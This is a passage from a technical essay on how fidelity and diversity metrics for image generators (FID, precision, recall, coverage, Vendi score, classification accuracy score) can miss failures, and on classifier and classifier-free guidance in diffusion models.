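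But collapse is often partial. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) built artificial data with ten clusters and a generator that gradually moved its outputs into one of them. Recall barely changed until that cluster held 90% of the outputs. The few generated points left in the other clusters have distant neighbours, so their balls are large and still contain most of the real points there.

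Recall is similarly vulnerable to outliers. When Naeem and colleagues added the strangest 10% or so of a GAN's pictures to the rest, many of them distorted, recall rose by 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms. Adversarial samples with no recognizable content could raise recall in the same way, and a reader would mistake the increase for greater diversity.

Naeem and colleagues propose two replacements that draw balls only around real points:

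density = (1/kM) × sum, over the M generated points, of the number of real balls containing the point

coverage = share of real balls that contain at least one generated point

A generated point next to a lone real outlier counts fully towards precision but adds little to density. In tests by Naeem and colleagues, adding the strange pictures changed coverage by less than 2%. They also derive the expected scores for a perfect generator, which are a density of 1 and, when the two sets are the same size, a coverage of about 1 − 1/2^k, or 97% for k = 5. No such formula exists for precision and recall. For two sets of 64-dimensional artificial data drawn from the same distribution, they measured a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67, which a reader could easily mistake for the scores of a mediocre generator.

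For the corgis, with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures and k = 5, their formula gives a coverage of 25% when the generator makes only close-ups. If 85% of the generated pictures are close-ups and 5% are of each other kind, coverage is about 70%, compared with 97% for a perfect generator, while recall might hardly change. Density stays at about 1 in both cases.

### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (2022) measures diversity without any real data. The user chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical outputs and 0 for completely different ones, and applies it to every pair in a set of n outputs. This gives an n × n table, which one divides by n. With λ_i for the eigenvalues of the result,

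Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ_i log λ_i )

The score is the effective number of distinct outputs. A thousand copies of one picture score 1, and a thousand completely different pictures score 1,000. If 90% of the outputs are copies of one picture and 10% are copies of another, the score is 1.38.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a parameter q to the Vendi Score that sets how much rare items count. For two distinct items with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, q = 0.1 gives a score of 1.90, close to a plain count of two. Infinite q gives 1/0.9, or 1.11, because the score then depends almost entirely on the most frequent item. The paper recommends a small q for measuring diversity and infinite q for finding duplicates.

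Researchers often report a similar measure in reward training, the average distance between pairs of outputs. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), LPIPS, a common distance measure, mainly reflects colour and texture, while DreamSim also reflects layout, pose and content. Images of the same dog in the same pose under different lighting could therefore score as more varied by LPIPS than by DreamSim.

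None of these diversity measures accounts for fidelity. A varied set of images can score high even if every image is random static or shows the wrong thing.

### Realistic pictures of the wrong class

Suppose we ask a generator for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes equally often, and it always draws the next class on the list instead, in realistic and varied pictures. The attribute rate is 0%, but the batch as a whole contains the same mixture of pictures as a perfect generator's output. Its FID, precision, recall, density, coverage, Vendi score and Inception Score are therefore exactly as good. Better features or more samples would not make the error detectable, because none of these formulas includes the requested class.

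The opposite mistake is to steer an unconditional model towards a single class and compare the results with all of ImageNet. Even perfect images of corgis then have poor recall and a poor FID because ImageNet contains many other classes, although the user intended this loss of diversity.

Computing the metrics separately for each class helps detect pictures of the wrong class. If the pictures made for "corgi" are compared only with real corgis, a generator that draws another class gets a worse FID and lower precision and coverage, as long as the features distinguish the classes. Per-class values also reveal collapse that pooled values miss. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared weak and strong guidance for one ImageNet model. With strong guidance, the pictures within each class were visibly more alike and the per-class Vendi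 score fell. The overall score, which mostly reflects how different the classes are from one another, rose with almost every feature network tested.

Per-class metrics are computed from much less data. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, fewer than the 2,048 features, so a covariance matrix estimated from them can't describe variation in every direction. Stein and colleagues had 100 generated pictures per class and judged that too few for reliable nearest-neighbour metrics.

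They also change little when only some outputs are wrong. Again using a single feature, suppose real corgis have mean 0, another class has mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If all outputs belong to the other class, the distance is 4. If 10% do, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 1.17, so the distance is only 0.07, less than 2% of 4. Precision falls by at most 10 points, and by less if some of the wrong pictures lie inside balls around real corgis, as pictures of a similar breed might. Someone who doesn't know a perfect generator's precision could miss a fall of that size, so per-class metrics are better at detecting gross failure than at estimating the attribute rate.

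### Classification accuracy score

The classification accuracy score does use the requested class. Researchers label each generated image with the class they requested, train a new classifier on these images, and measure its accuracy on real photographs. If the generator always drew the class after the requested one on the list, the new classifier would mislabel nearly every photograph. If the generator produced static that fooled the steering classifier, the new classifier would learn little about real objects. If it produced the same close-up of a corgi repeatedly, the new classifier would be unable to recognise a corgi at a distance.

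*Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) compared classifiers trained on generated ImageNet pictures with one trained on the original photographs. Accuracy was 27.9% lower when the pictures came from BigGAN-deep, then a leading GAN. Pictures from two other types of generator produced substantially more accurate classifiers than the GAN's did. The test also identified particular classes that the generators had failed to capture, and these failures were previously unreported. Neither the Inception Score nor FID predicted the results.

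The score still combines several failures in one number. *Conditional Generation from Unconditional Diffusion Models using Denoiser Representations* (2023) used it on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset, and reports that a classifier trained on its generated pictures reached 45.09% accuracy on real ones, well above the alternatives it tried. The paper attributes this to higher quality and greater diversity, but pictures that match their labels more often could have the same effect. A classifier can also learn a class reasonably well from partly wrong labels, so the score may hardly change when the share of pictures with the attribute drops from 100% to 90%. For one class, the accuracy on real photographs of that class is more informative than the average, though it also can't show whether any single output has the attribute.

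### Features related to the steering classifier

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) examines a consequence of taking features from a classifier. A single layer of Inception-v3 computes each class score as a weighted sum of the 2,048 features that FID and precision use. An image that gets a high "corgi" score without showing a corgi must therefore have features with a high weighted sum for that class. Its features resemble a real corgi picture's along that one direction in feature space, so FID and precision can't detect the error there, though differences in other directions may still reveal it.

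If the steering classifier is Inception-v3, the network FID uses to extract features, both measures are subject to the same mistakes. If it is another network trained on the same labelled photographs, it may or may not share Inception-v3's mistakes. When the mistakes are shared, FID can't serve as an independent check, because an error that raises the steering score may also move the features closer to those of the intended class.

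Classifier features can also leave out much of the image. Stein and colleagues mapped which regions most affected the Fréchet distance. With Inception-v3, these regions were usually outside the face in a dataset of faces. In bedroom images, they centred on a single object and corresponded to the ImageNet class to which the network gave the highest probability. With DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, the distance usually depended on the whole scene as well as the main objects.

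Yang and colleagues continued training an ImageNet generator to reduce its Fréchet distance in the features of one network, then measured the distance in the features of other networks. To make the results comparable, they divided each distance by the distance between real validation photographs and the training set, so a value of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training set as real photographs are.

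| Features used in training | Inception | SigLIP | CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.98 | 31.0 | 23.3 | 3.31 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 0.81 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 14.4 | 13.2 | 6.42 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 3.6 | 10.8 | 7.71 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.68 |

Training on Inception features brought FID below that of real photographs. But when measured with CLIP features, which were not used in training, the generated pictures were more than 20 times as far from the training set as real photographs were. Training on SigLIP features more than doubled FID but halved the CLIP distance, and Yang and colleagues found that the objects in these pictures had better structure. SigLIP and CLIP both learned by matching images with captions, so their agreement alone is weak evidence. But training on features from MAE, which learned without captions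 by filling in hidden parts of images, also reduced the CLIP distance considerably.

Optimising FID can make images worse by broader measures. Training one small generator on Inception features lowered its FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but raised its FDr⁶, a ratio averaged over six networks, from 15.7 to 22.5. Part of this may be due to a simultaneous change from many denoising steps to one. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting FDr⁶, but warn that it depends on the choice of networks and does not replace human evaluation.

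### Tests against human judgement

Stein and colleagues carried out what was then the largest comparison of such metrics with human judgement. They generated 100,000 pictures from each of 41 models, trained on four datasets: CIFAR10 (small pictures in ten classes), ImageNet, faces and bedrooms. Over 1,000 paid participants looked at one picture at a time and decided whether it was real or generated, giving 207,000 answers. A model's human error rate is the share of its pictures that participants got wrong, so more realistic models have higher rates.

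No common metric computed with Inception features correlated strongly with the human error rate, except on CIFAR10. People found diffusion models the most realistic on every dataset except faces, yet FID often ranked GANs above them. Differences in diversity did not explain this. GigaGAN, for example, had a better FID than most of the diffusion models on ImageNet, although its per-class diversity was further from that of real photographs. When DINOv2 replaced Inception-v3, the Fréchet distance largely agreed with human judgement. Precision did not reliably do so even with DINOv2 features.

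The experiment also covered memorisation, in which a generator copies its training pictures. Two metrics that should detect copying gave nearly the same results when Stein and colleagues compared the outputs with test photographs the models had never seen instead of the training pictures, so the metrics must have been measuring something other than copying.

The participants judged only realism, not whether a picture showed the intended class, so a metric that agreed perfectly with them could still miss a wrong class. The models are also from 2023 or earlier. Yang and colleagues ran a smaller human test on recent models. People preferred the generators with the extra training to the original versions, but they still preferred real photographs to the best generator, even though its FID was less than half that of real photographs.

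### Simple tests that the metrics fail

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity metrics on artificial data, using simple tests based on known failures of such metrics. Every metric failed many of the tests. Coverage detected when a generator gradually neglected nine of ten clusters and recall did not, as Naeem and colleagues had found. But when the generator also produced new clusters, recall passed the test and coverage failed. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another.

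Räisä and colleagues made real and generated data that differed greatly in one dimension and were identical in many others, and none of the twelve metrics detected the difference as it should. Most of the metrics depend on straight-line distances between points, in which the many matching dimensions outweigh the one that differs. This failure matters especially for steering because outputs with and without the intended attribute, such as glasses in a portrait, may have nearly the same features.

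The tests use artificial data, and a metric that fails some of them can still be useful for comparing two versions of one generator. Some of the results are also unstable. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) reran the original code to test two replacement metrics it proposes, and seven of the published pass-or-fail results changed because the random numbers differed between runs. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) raises a more basic problem, which is that nobody has fully established that estimates from the published precision and recall metrics approach the right value as sample size grows.

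For a generator that draws many classes on request, the main failures affect the metrics roughly as follows.

| Failure | Inception Score | FID | Precision, density | Recall, coverage | Vendi score | Classification accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, varied pictures of the wrong class, all classes pooled | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change | Falls sharply |
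| The same, each class measured separately | Not informative | Worsens if features separate the classes | Fall if features separate the classes | Fall if features separate the classes | May not change | Falls sharply |
| Unrecognisable pictures that also fool Inception-v3 | Can approach 1,000 | May miss part of the error | May miss part of the error | Recall may rise | Can be high | Falls |
| One good picture per class, repeated | Can reach 1,000 | Usually worsens | Stay high | Fall | Falls to 1 within each class | Falls |
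| Some kinds of picture within a class become rare | Little change | Worsens, but could also mean a shift | Stay high | Coverage falls, recall may not | Falls within the class | Falls for real pictures of those kinds |
| Blurred or distorted pictures of the right class | Usually falls | Usually worsens | Usually fall | Recall may rise | Unclear | May fall |
| Copies of many varied training pictures | Stays high | Stays good | Stay high | Stay high | Stays high | Stays high |

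## Classifier guidance in diffusion models

Dhariwal and Nichol judged classifier guidance by FID, Inception Score, precision and recall, and looked at some of the pictures. None of the four metrics takes the requested class into account. Their results therefore show that guidance makes pictures more realistic, but do not settle whether it produces the requested class or only raises the classifier's score.

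### One sampling step

At each step, the denoising network predicts a Gaussian with mean μ and variance Σ. A guided sampler shifts the mean to μ + sΣg, where s is the guidance scale and g is the classifier's input gradient for the wanted class. It then samples the slightly less noisy image x_{t−1} from the shifted Gaussian.

Suppose the curve for one pixel value has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the gradient is 2. The variance is 0.01, so at s = 1 guidance moves the mean by 0.02, a fifth of the typical noise added at that step. At s = 10 it moves the mean by 0.2, twice the typical noise. Guidance multiplies the gradient by the variance, so the same gradient moves a picture further at steps where the denoiser leaves more uncertainty.

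The shift comes from applying Bayes' rule to a single step. The sampler should draw x_{t−1} in proportion to the denoiser's curve times p(y|x_{t−1})^s, but p(y|x) is a neural network, and there is usually no practical way to sample from that product exactly. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore replace the classifier's log-probability with a straight line through the proposed mean:

log p(y|x) ≈ log p(y|μ) + (x − μ)ᵀg

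The log of the denoiser's curve is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), plus a constant. Adding s times the straight line and completing the square gives

−½(x − μ − sΣg)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ − sΣg) + a constant

which is the log of a bell curve with the same variance Σ and the new mean μ + sΣg.

The straight line is a good substitute only if the classifier's log-probability bends little over the distance that one step can cover. Dhariwal and Nichol defend it by pointing out that Σ shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. To see how it fails, suppose that the log-probability of a single pixel value bends downwards with a constant second derivative of −h. The exact product then has its mean at

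μ + sσ²g / (1 + shσ²)

so the straight line overshoots by a factor of 1 + shσ². With h = 5 in the pixel example, the overshoot is 5% at s = 1 and 50% at s = 10. The approximation is therefore poor when there are few steps, when the classifier's output changes abruptly from one picture to a similar one, or when the guidance scale is high. The published algorithm also takes the gradient at x_t, although the derivation takes it at μ, and this difference too matters less as steps get smaller.

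DDIM, a faster sampler, adds no noise, so there is no variance to multiply the gradient by. Dhariwal and Nichol instead multiply the gradient by the current noise level and subtract the result from the network's noise prediction. Of the guidance scales they tried on 256×256-pixel ImageNet images, they chose 2.5 for 25 DDIM steps and 1 for 250 ordinary steps. A guidance scale is therefore hard to interpret without the sampler and the number of steps.

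### What stronger guidance repaired and what it cost

The classifier for these pictures had 54 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the generator. Dhariwal and Nichol used it to guide two generators, one unconditional and one conditional. The conditional generator was trained with the class as an input, so its output was directed toward the right class even without guidance.

| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
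|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | None | 26.21 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | None | 10.94 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

At scale 1, guidance raised the unconditional generator's FID from about 26 to 33 and worsened every other metric except recall. In theory, scale 1 should hardly change the batch as a whole. It sorts the generator's pictures by class, and if the requests match the class proportions in the generator's own output, recombining the classes gives the original mixture. This is true even if the classifier is mistaken, as long as its probabilities add up to 1. Mismatched class proportions might explain part of the rise in FID, but the rest must come from how the sampler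 applies Bayes' rule step by step.

Ho and Salimans point out that guiding a conditional model at scale w should in theory give the same result as guiding an unconditional one at scale w + 1. An unguided conditional model, which learns the class directly, therefore has the same target as an unconditional model that follows the classifier's gradient at scale 1. In the table, the conditional model did far better on both FID (10.94 versus 33.03) and Inception Score (101 versus 33).

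The differences that Zhao and Schwing measured are more likely due to errors in the learned networks and the linear approximation than to the assumption they blame, that noise acts on an image in the same way whatever its class. The noising process does not depend on the class, so this assumption holds by construction.

A higher scale helped because, with 1,000 classes, even a small classifier probability for the wrong pictures can spoil the result at scale 1. Suppose the generator draws a corgi once in 1,000 pictures, and the classifier gives a corgi score of 0.9 to pictures of corgis and 0.001 to all others. By Bayes' rule, corgis have a weight of 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.0009, and all other pictures together have a weight of about 0.0010. Only 47% of the steered pictures then show corgis, and the average score is 0.43. At s = 2, the classifier scores are squared, so the 0.001 falls to a millionth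 and 99.9% of the pictures show corgis.

That average is close to the 50% that Dhariwal and Nichol saw at a guidance scale of 1. But by this arithmetic, nearly half of their pictures would have shown the right class, and they describe a more general mismatch. A leak is probably only part of the explanation, along with errors in carrying out each step.

A guidance scale of 10 fixed the mismatch and lowered FID to 12.00, close to that of the unguided conditional generator. But recall fell from 0.63 to 0.44. The comparison covered all of ImageNet, so the intended narrowing to a single class does not explain this drop. sFID, a variant of FID based on features that preserve spatial information, rose from 6.35 to 10.40. By that measure, the layout of the images became less like that of real photographs, even though ordinary FID improved.

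For the conditional generator, scale 1 gave the best FID in the table. Raising the scale to 10 doubled FID and cut recall to 0.32, but increased the Inception Score by another 97 points. Anyone tuning the scale by Inception Score alone would have chosen the less varied pictures. Dhariwal and Nichol found the same pattern when they varied the scale more finely at 128 by 128 pixels, where FID was best at an intermediate value. They also compared a few guided pictures with the most similar training photographs and found no copies.

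*What does guidance do?* (2024) later tested the same unconditional generator and classifier, using 25 DDIM steps. It reports that low guidance scales did not concentrate the pictures enough on the right class and that very high scales introduced visual oddities. Judged by eye, scale 5 looked best.

Favouring the highest scores always loses some variety, as the tilted distribution showed. Guidance loses more because it applies the power s too early, while the picture is still noisy. A half-noised picture can still turn into many different finished ones, and a perfect noise-aware classifier would give it the average of their scores. Guidance raises that average to the power s, whereas exact tilting raises each finished picture's score to the power s and then takes the average. If s = 10 and a noisy picture is equally likely to finish with a score of 0.9 or 0.1, exact tilting weights it by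 the average of 0.9^10 and 0.1^10, which is about 0.17, while guidance weights it by 0.5^10, or about 0.001.

A noisy picture that is certain to finish at 0.9 gets a weight of 0.35 under either rule. Exact tilting therefore gives the uncertain picture half the weight of the certain one, while guidance gives it about 1/360 of that weight. Strong guidance steers sampling away from noisy pictures whose class is still undecided, including many that would have turned out well. Zhao and Schwing saw this effect in experiments with data on a line, where paths bent away from the classifier's decision boundary and bent further as the scale increased.

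### Whether guidance attacks its own metrics

Dhariwal and Nichol claim that they could raise the scale tenfold without obtaining adversarial examples. They base this claim on these metrics and on visual inspection. They report no accuracy from a second classifier and no human labels for the guided images.

Ho and Salimans ask whether classifier guidance improves FID and the Inception Score simply because it is adversarial against classifiers like the one these metrics use. The concern is reasonable because both metrics rely on Inception-v3, which was trained on the same labels as the guidance classifier and may make the same mistakes.

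Their answer was to build a form of guidance without a classifier. In classifier-free guidance, a single denoising network learns to work both with and without the class, because training hides the class label from it at random. Hiding it 10% or 20% of the time worked better than hiding it half the time. During sampling, the network predicts the noise twice at each step, and the sampler combines the predictions as

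(1 + w) ε(x_t, y) − w ε(x_t)

where ε(x_t, y) is the prediction with the class, ε(x_t) is the prediction without it, and w is the guidance strength. At w = 0 this is an ordinary conditional generator. A larger w exaggerates whatever difference the class makes. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, by which p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y)/p(x), so with perfect predictions the difference between the two would point in the same direction as a classifier's gradient.

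On ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 sampling steps, Ho and Salimans obtained the following results.

| Strength w | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

The best FID is better than the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol reached at this size with classifier guidance. The comparison slightly favors the newer method because it runs the large network twice per step. With half as many steps, its best FID was 3.02.

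The experiment shows that a generator can get these metric gains without a classifier's gradient. An FID that improves at low guidance strength, then worsens as Inception Score rises, is therefore not evidence of an attack on its own. Ho and Salimans add that the difference between two learned noise predictions is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier, so their method cannot be interpreted as a gradient attack.

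But the similar curves are weak evidence about classifier guidance, because two methods can produce them for different reasons. One might produce clearer corgis, while the other produces somewhat clearer corgis along with patterns that improve metrics based on Inception-v3. Barratt and Sharma's noise images have no recognisable content, yet their Inception Score is close to the maximum. Ho and Salimans evaluated their images only with FID and the Inception Score, the two metrics in doubt, and did not test whether classifier-guided images contain the right class.

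Guidance without a classifier can also amplify learned errors, because the guidance weight w multiplies the difference between two imperfect predictions. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) summarises an analysis by Chidambaram and colleagues of simple one-dimensional data with two classes. As the weight grew, samples gathered at the edges of their class, and at large weights even a small error in the network could send them far outside the real data. *Angle Domain Guidance* finds that with more dimensions and more classes, only the outermost classes show this crowding at the edges.

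Testing classifier-guided pictures with classifiers that were not used for the guidance is a more direct way to settle the dispute. Dinh, Liu and Xu at the University of Sydney have done this in two papers.

### Confident pictures with the wrong features

*Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance* (Dinh, Liu and Xu, 2023) describes two defects of classifier guidance on ImageNet. Some pictures get very high confidence for the requested class but have wrong or unrecognisable features, such as a "leopard" without a leopard's face. Others show the class but lack variety. For Brittany spaniels, guidance kept producing front-facing heads, while real photographs show the dogs in action and in different surroundings. For other breeds, the pictures kept repeating a front-stretching pose or a green grass background.

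They explain both defects by the fact that a classifier's probabilities must add up to 1. Raising the probability of "Brittany spaniel" lowers that of "English springer", and with it, they argue, suppresses features that the two breeds share. The formula for the gradient suggests a slightly different account. A classifier computes a raw score ℓ_i for each class i and converts these scores into probabilities p_i. For the requested class c,

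∇ log p_c = Σ p_i (∇ℓ_c − ∇ℓ_i)

A feature that raises the raw scores of two spaniel breeds equally does not affect the comparison between them. When the main competing class is another spaniel, the gradient favors the face, which distinguishes the breeds. It does little to encourage a running dog's body, though it does not discourage one.

Their remedy, Progressive Guidance, replaces the single gradient with a weighted mixture:

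Σ w_i ∇ log p(y_i|x)

The weights w_i add up to 1, and the requested class always has the largest weight. To set the starting weights, Dinh and colleagues had ChatGPT write a description of each class and used CLIP to measure how similar the descriptions were. For a leopard, the weights began at 0.0022 for "leopard", 0.0016 for "tiger" and 0.0014 for "panther", so at first the guidance hardly favoured leopards over anything else. The leopard's weight rose to 0.36 halfway through sampling and 0.99 by the end. The early steps could form the general appearance of a big cat before the later steps added the features specific to a leopard.

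This mixture pulls the classifier's probabilities towards the chosen weights instead of towards certainty. Both the starting weights and the schedule for changing them affect image quality. When Dinh and colleagues kept the starting weights throughout, FID on small ImageNet pictures was 73.10, compared with 5.16 for the full method and 6.40 for ordinary guidance. When they kept the schedule but started with equal weights for all classes, FID was 16.39, so including other classes helps only if they are related to the requested one.

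To measure adversarial effects, they averaged the accuracy of several ready-made image classifiers, none of which had guided the sampler. They adjusted the guidance scales to give the compared methods nearly equal FIDs. The results below are for a conditional generator at 256 by 256 pixels. EDS, another technique, strengthens the guidance late in sampling, when the classifier's gradient tends to fade.

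| Guidance | Accuracy of the other classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier guidance | 79.65% | 4.58 |
| Classifier guidance with Progressive Guidance | 85.04% | 4.56 |
| Classifier guidance with EDS | 83.31% | 3.96 |
| Classifier guidance with EDS and Progressive Guidance | 86.60% | 3.90 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 87.14% | 3.95 |

Progressive Guidance raised the accuracy by more than 5 points while FID stayed almost the same, which confirms that FID can miss a difference in how often pictures show the requested class. In the last three rows, at nearly equal FID, other classifiers recognised the class in 87% of classifier-free pictures and 83% of those made with a classifier's gradient. This gap would be expected if following the gradient produced some features that only the guidance classifier recognises. The gap is small, though, and Progressive Guidance closed most of it.

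The gain in variety is less consistent. On the same conditional generator, Progressive Guidance raised precision from 0.81 to 0.85 but lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.49. With the unconditional generator, recall rose only from 0.45 to 0.46. The evidence for greater variety is stronger at high guidance scales, where recall declined more slowly than under ordinary guidance. Dinh and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not prevent the denoiser from sometimes overpowering the classifier, which leaves a picture with neither the right features nor a high score. Such a picture is not adversarial, and the user can at least take the low score as a warning.

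Dinh, Liu and Xu found a much larger gap in *Compress Guidance in Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2024). They trained a second classifier with the same architecture and performance as the guidance classifier but different weights. The guidance classifier assigned 90.8% of the guided ImageNet pictures to the requested class. The second classifier did so for 62.5%, and ResNet152, an ordinary image classifier, for 34.2%. The guidance classifier's error was low within about the first 120 of 250 steps, before the pictures had a clear structure, while the second classifier's error stayed high until near the end. In one example, guidance towards "goldfish" concentrated on the colour orange and neglected the fish's other features.

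These figures partly support both sides. The twin would match the requested class 0.1% of the time by chance, so 62.5% means that guidance put real evidence of the class into many of the pictures. But the score drops by 28 points when an equally good classifier is used instead, so it is a poor estimate of the attribute rate. The twin's figure is not the attribute rate either, since classifiers also mislabel some genuine pictures. The accuracies in the 2023 paper may be higher because its generator is already conditioned on the requested class, even without the classifier.

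Dinh and colleagues' remedy was to skip the classifier's gradient at many of the steps, which produced better and more varied pictures than guidance at every step. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) shows that guidance can also produce natural-looking pictures that classifiers mislabel, so using a diffusion model does not rule out adversarial samples.

### Where classifier guidance is still used

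Classifier-free guidance has largely replaced classifier guidance for generating images from class names or text. Zhao and Schwing called it the de facto standard in 2025. However, it requires a generator that learned about the attribute during training, and many users want an attribute that the generator's developers never labelled.

Classifier guidance remains useful for steering an existing diffusion model towards new conditions. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, from January 2026, still describes it as a standard technique because retraining a diffusion model for every new condition is expensive. Protein and molecular design, which Vaeth and colleagues mention, is an example when chemists want to steer an existing generator towards a newly measured property. Classifier guidance can also take less computing time. Dinh and colleagues needed 341 GPU hours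 to generate 50,000 pictures with it, compared with 487 for classifier-free guidance.

Some recent work avoids training a noise-aware classifier by using a ready-made one. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) gives the classifier the denoiser's current prediction of the finished picture instead of the noisy picture. At high noise levels, a ready-made ResNet was better calibrated than a classifier fine-tuned on noisy pictures, meaning its predicted probabilities were closer to how often it was right.

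*Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that overconfidence still weakens guidance of this kind. The quarter of samples with the highest confidence had scores near 1 for most of the sampling process. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the classifier's probability for the intended class, so the guidance is 500 times weaker at 99.9% than at 50%. A classifier that becomes confident too early therefore provides almost no guidance while most of the image is still undetermined.

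## Why classifier gradients mislead, and what robust training changes

Overconfidence weakens a classifier's guidance, but even a highly accurate classifier can give strong guidance in the wrong direction. The gradient depends on how the class scores change when a picture changes slightly. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it depends only on which class scores highest for each test picture, and the test set doesn't contain the slightly changed versions.

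### Changing the gradient without changing the predictions

A classifier's raw class scores f_i(x) are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(g), which cancels:

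exp(f_i + g) / Σ_j exp(f_j + g) = exp(g) exp(f_i) / ( exp(g) Σ_j exp(f_j) ) = p_i

Adding the same function g of the picture to every logit leaves the probabilities, the predictions and the training loss unchanged for every picture, but it changes each logit's gradient by ∇g, which can be anything. If g were 1,000 times the brightness of the top-left pixel, every logit's gradient would point mainly at that pixel.

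Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) reproduce this proof in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* as a reason to distrust the gradients used in guidance. But guidance follows the gradient of log p, not of a logit. The proof's change to the logits leaves p the same at every x, so the gradient of log p also stays the same, as Srinivas and Fleuret themselves point out. The argument therefore applies to methods that search for pictures with a high logit, but not to classifier guidance.

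The two gradients differ because a logit can carry information that the probability does not. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret the logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised joint density of picture and class. Under this interpretation, the logit's gradient includes an implicit model of which pictures are likely, which softmax divides out. Guidance doesn't need that model because the diffusion model already supplies p(x).

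A second argument, in their appendix, does apply to guidance. They add a ripple ε sin(mx) to the loss, where ε is small and m is large. The loss changes by at most ε, but its slope can change by εm for each pixel. Suppose we add 0.001 sin(10,000x) to the difference between the two logits of a two-class classifier, where x is a single pixel value. The log-probability changes by at most 0.001, and the prediction can change only if the logits were already within 0.001 of each other. Yet where both classes have a probability of 0.5, the slope of the log-probability changes by up to 5, which is enough to reverse the gradient of 2 in the earlier pixel example.

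A ripple this fine would mostly act as noise. It repeats every 0.0006 units, while the sampler in that example moves the pixel by about 0.1 per step, so the error it causes would change sign almost at random. An error that kept the same direction over many steps would do more harm. Srinivas and Fleuret add that when a confident classifier's gradient has shrunk almost to zero, small irregularities left over from training can determine the gradient's direction.

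Srinivas and Fleuret also show that trained networks with similar accuracy can have gradients of very different quality. They trained several versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. One version, with an accuracy of 76.6%, had a penalty that kept its logit gradients small. Another, with an accuracy of 74.9%, had a penalty designed to make its implicit model of pictures worse. They then started from random inputs, followed each network's logit gradient uphill, and gave the resulting pictures to an independently trained classifier. It recognised the intended class in 80.1% of the first network's pictures and 16.4% of the second's. The unmodified network was the most accurate, at 78.0%, but the classifier recognised the intended class in only 59.5% of its pictures.

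Because one network was spoiled on purpose and all the searches used logits, these figures don't show how often guidance goes wrong in practice. They are also weak evidence about realism, since none of the pictures looked real, not even those from the network that reached 80.1%.

Other experiments altered gradients deliberately. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) trained image classifiers so that their input gradients matched an arbitrary patch of pixels in the top-left corner, with no loss of accuracy. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) moved text classifiers' largest gradients onto the first word of a sentence, or onto common words such as "the", while the predictions stayed similar.

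### Ordinary classifiers on noisy pictures

An ordinary classifier learns only from clean pictures. Researchers use "robust" both for noise-aware classifiers, which learn from noisy pictures, and for adversarially robust ones, which learn from pictures altered to fool them. Vaeth and colleagues, for example, use it in the first sense. The shared term can make results look more comparable than they are.

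Their ordinary classifier, whose accuracy soon fell to chance as noise increased, detected whether a face in the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs was female. To study its gradients, they made two versions of the same photograph at neighbouring noise levels, using the same noise pattern for both, and computed

‖change in gradient‖ / ‖change in picture‖

A high value means that the guidance direction can change abruptly between steps. The ordinary classifier had much higher values than the noise-aware one.

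The remedy mentioned earlier for ready-made classifiers, scoring the denoiser's estimate of the finished picture, helps here too. To compute the estimate, the sampler removes all the predicted noise ε from the current picture x_t at once:

x̂_0 = ( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε ) / √ᾱ_t

Here ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as noise replaces the original picture. With this one-step estimate, the classifier's accuracy stayed high on noisy pictures. Its gradients became much more stable, but were still less stable than the noise-aware classifier's.

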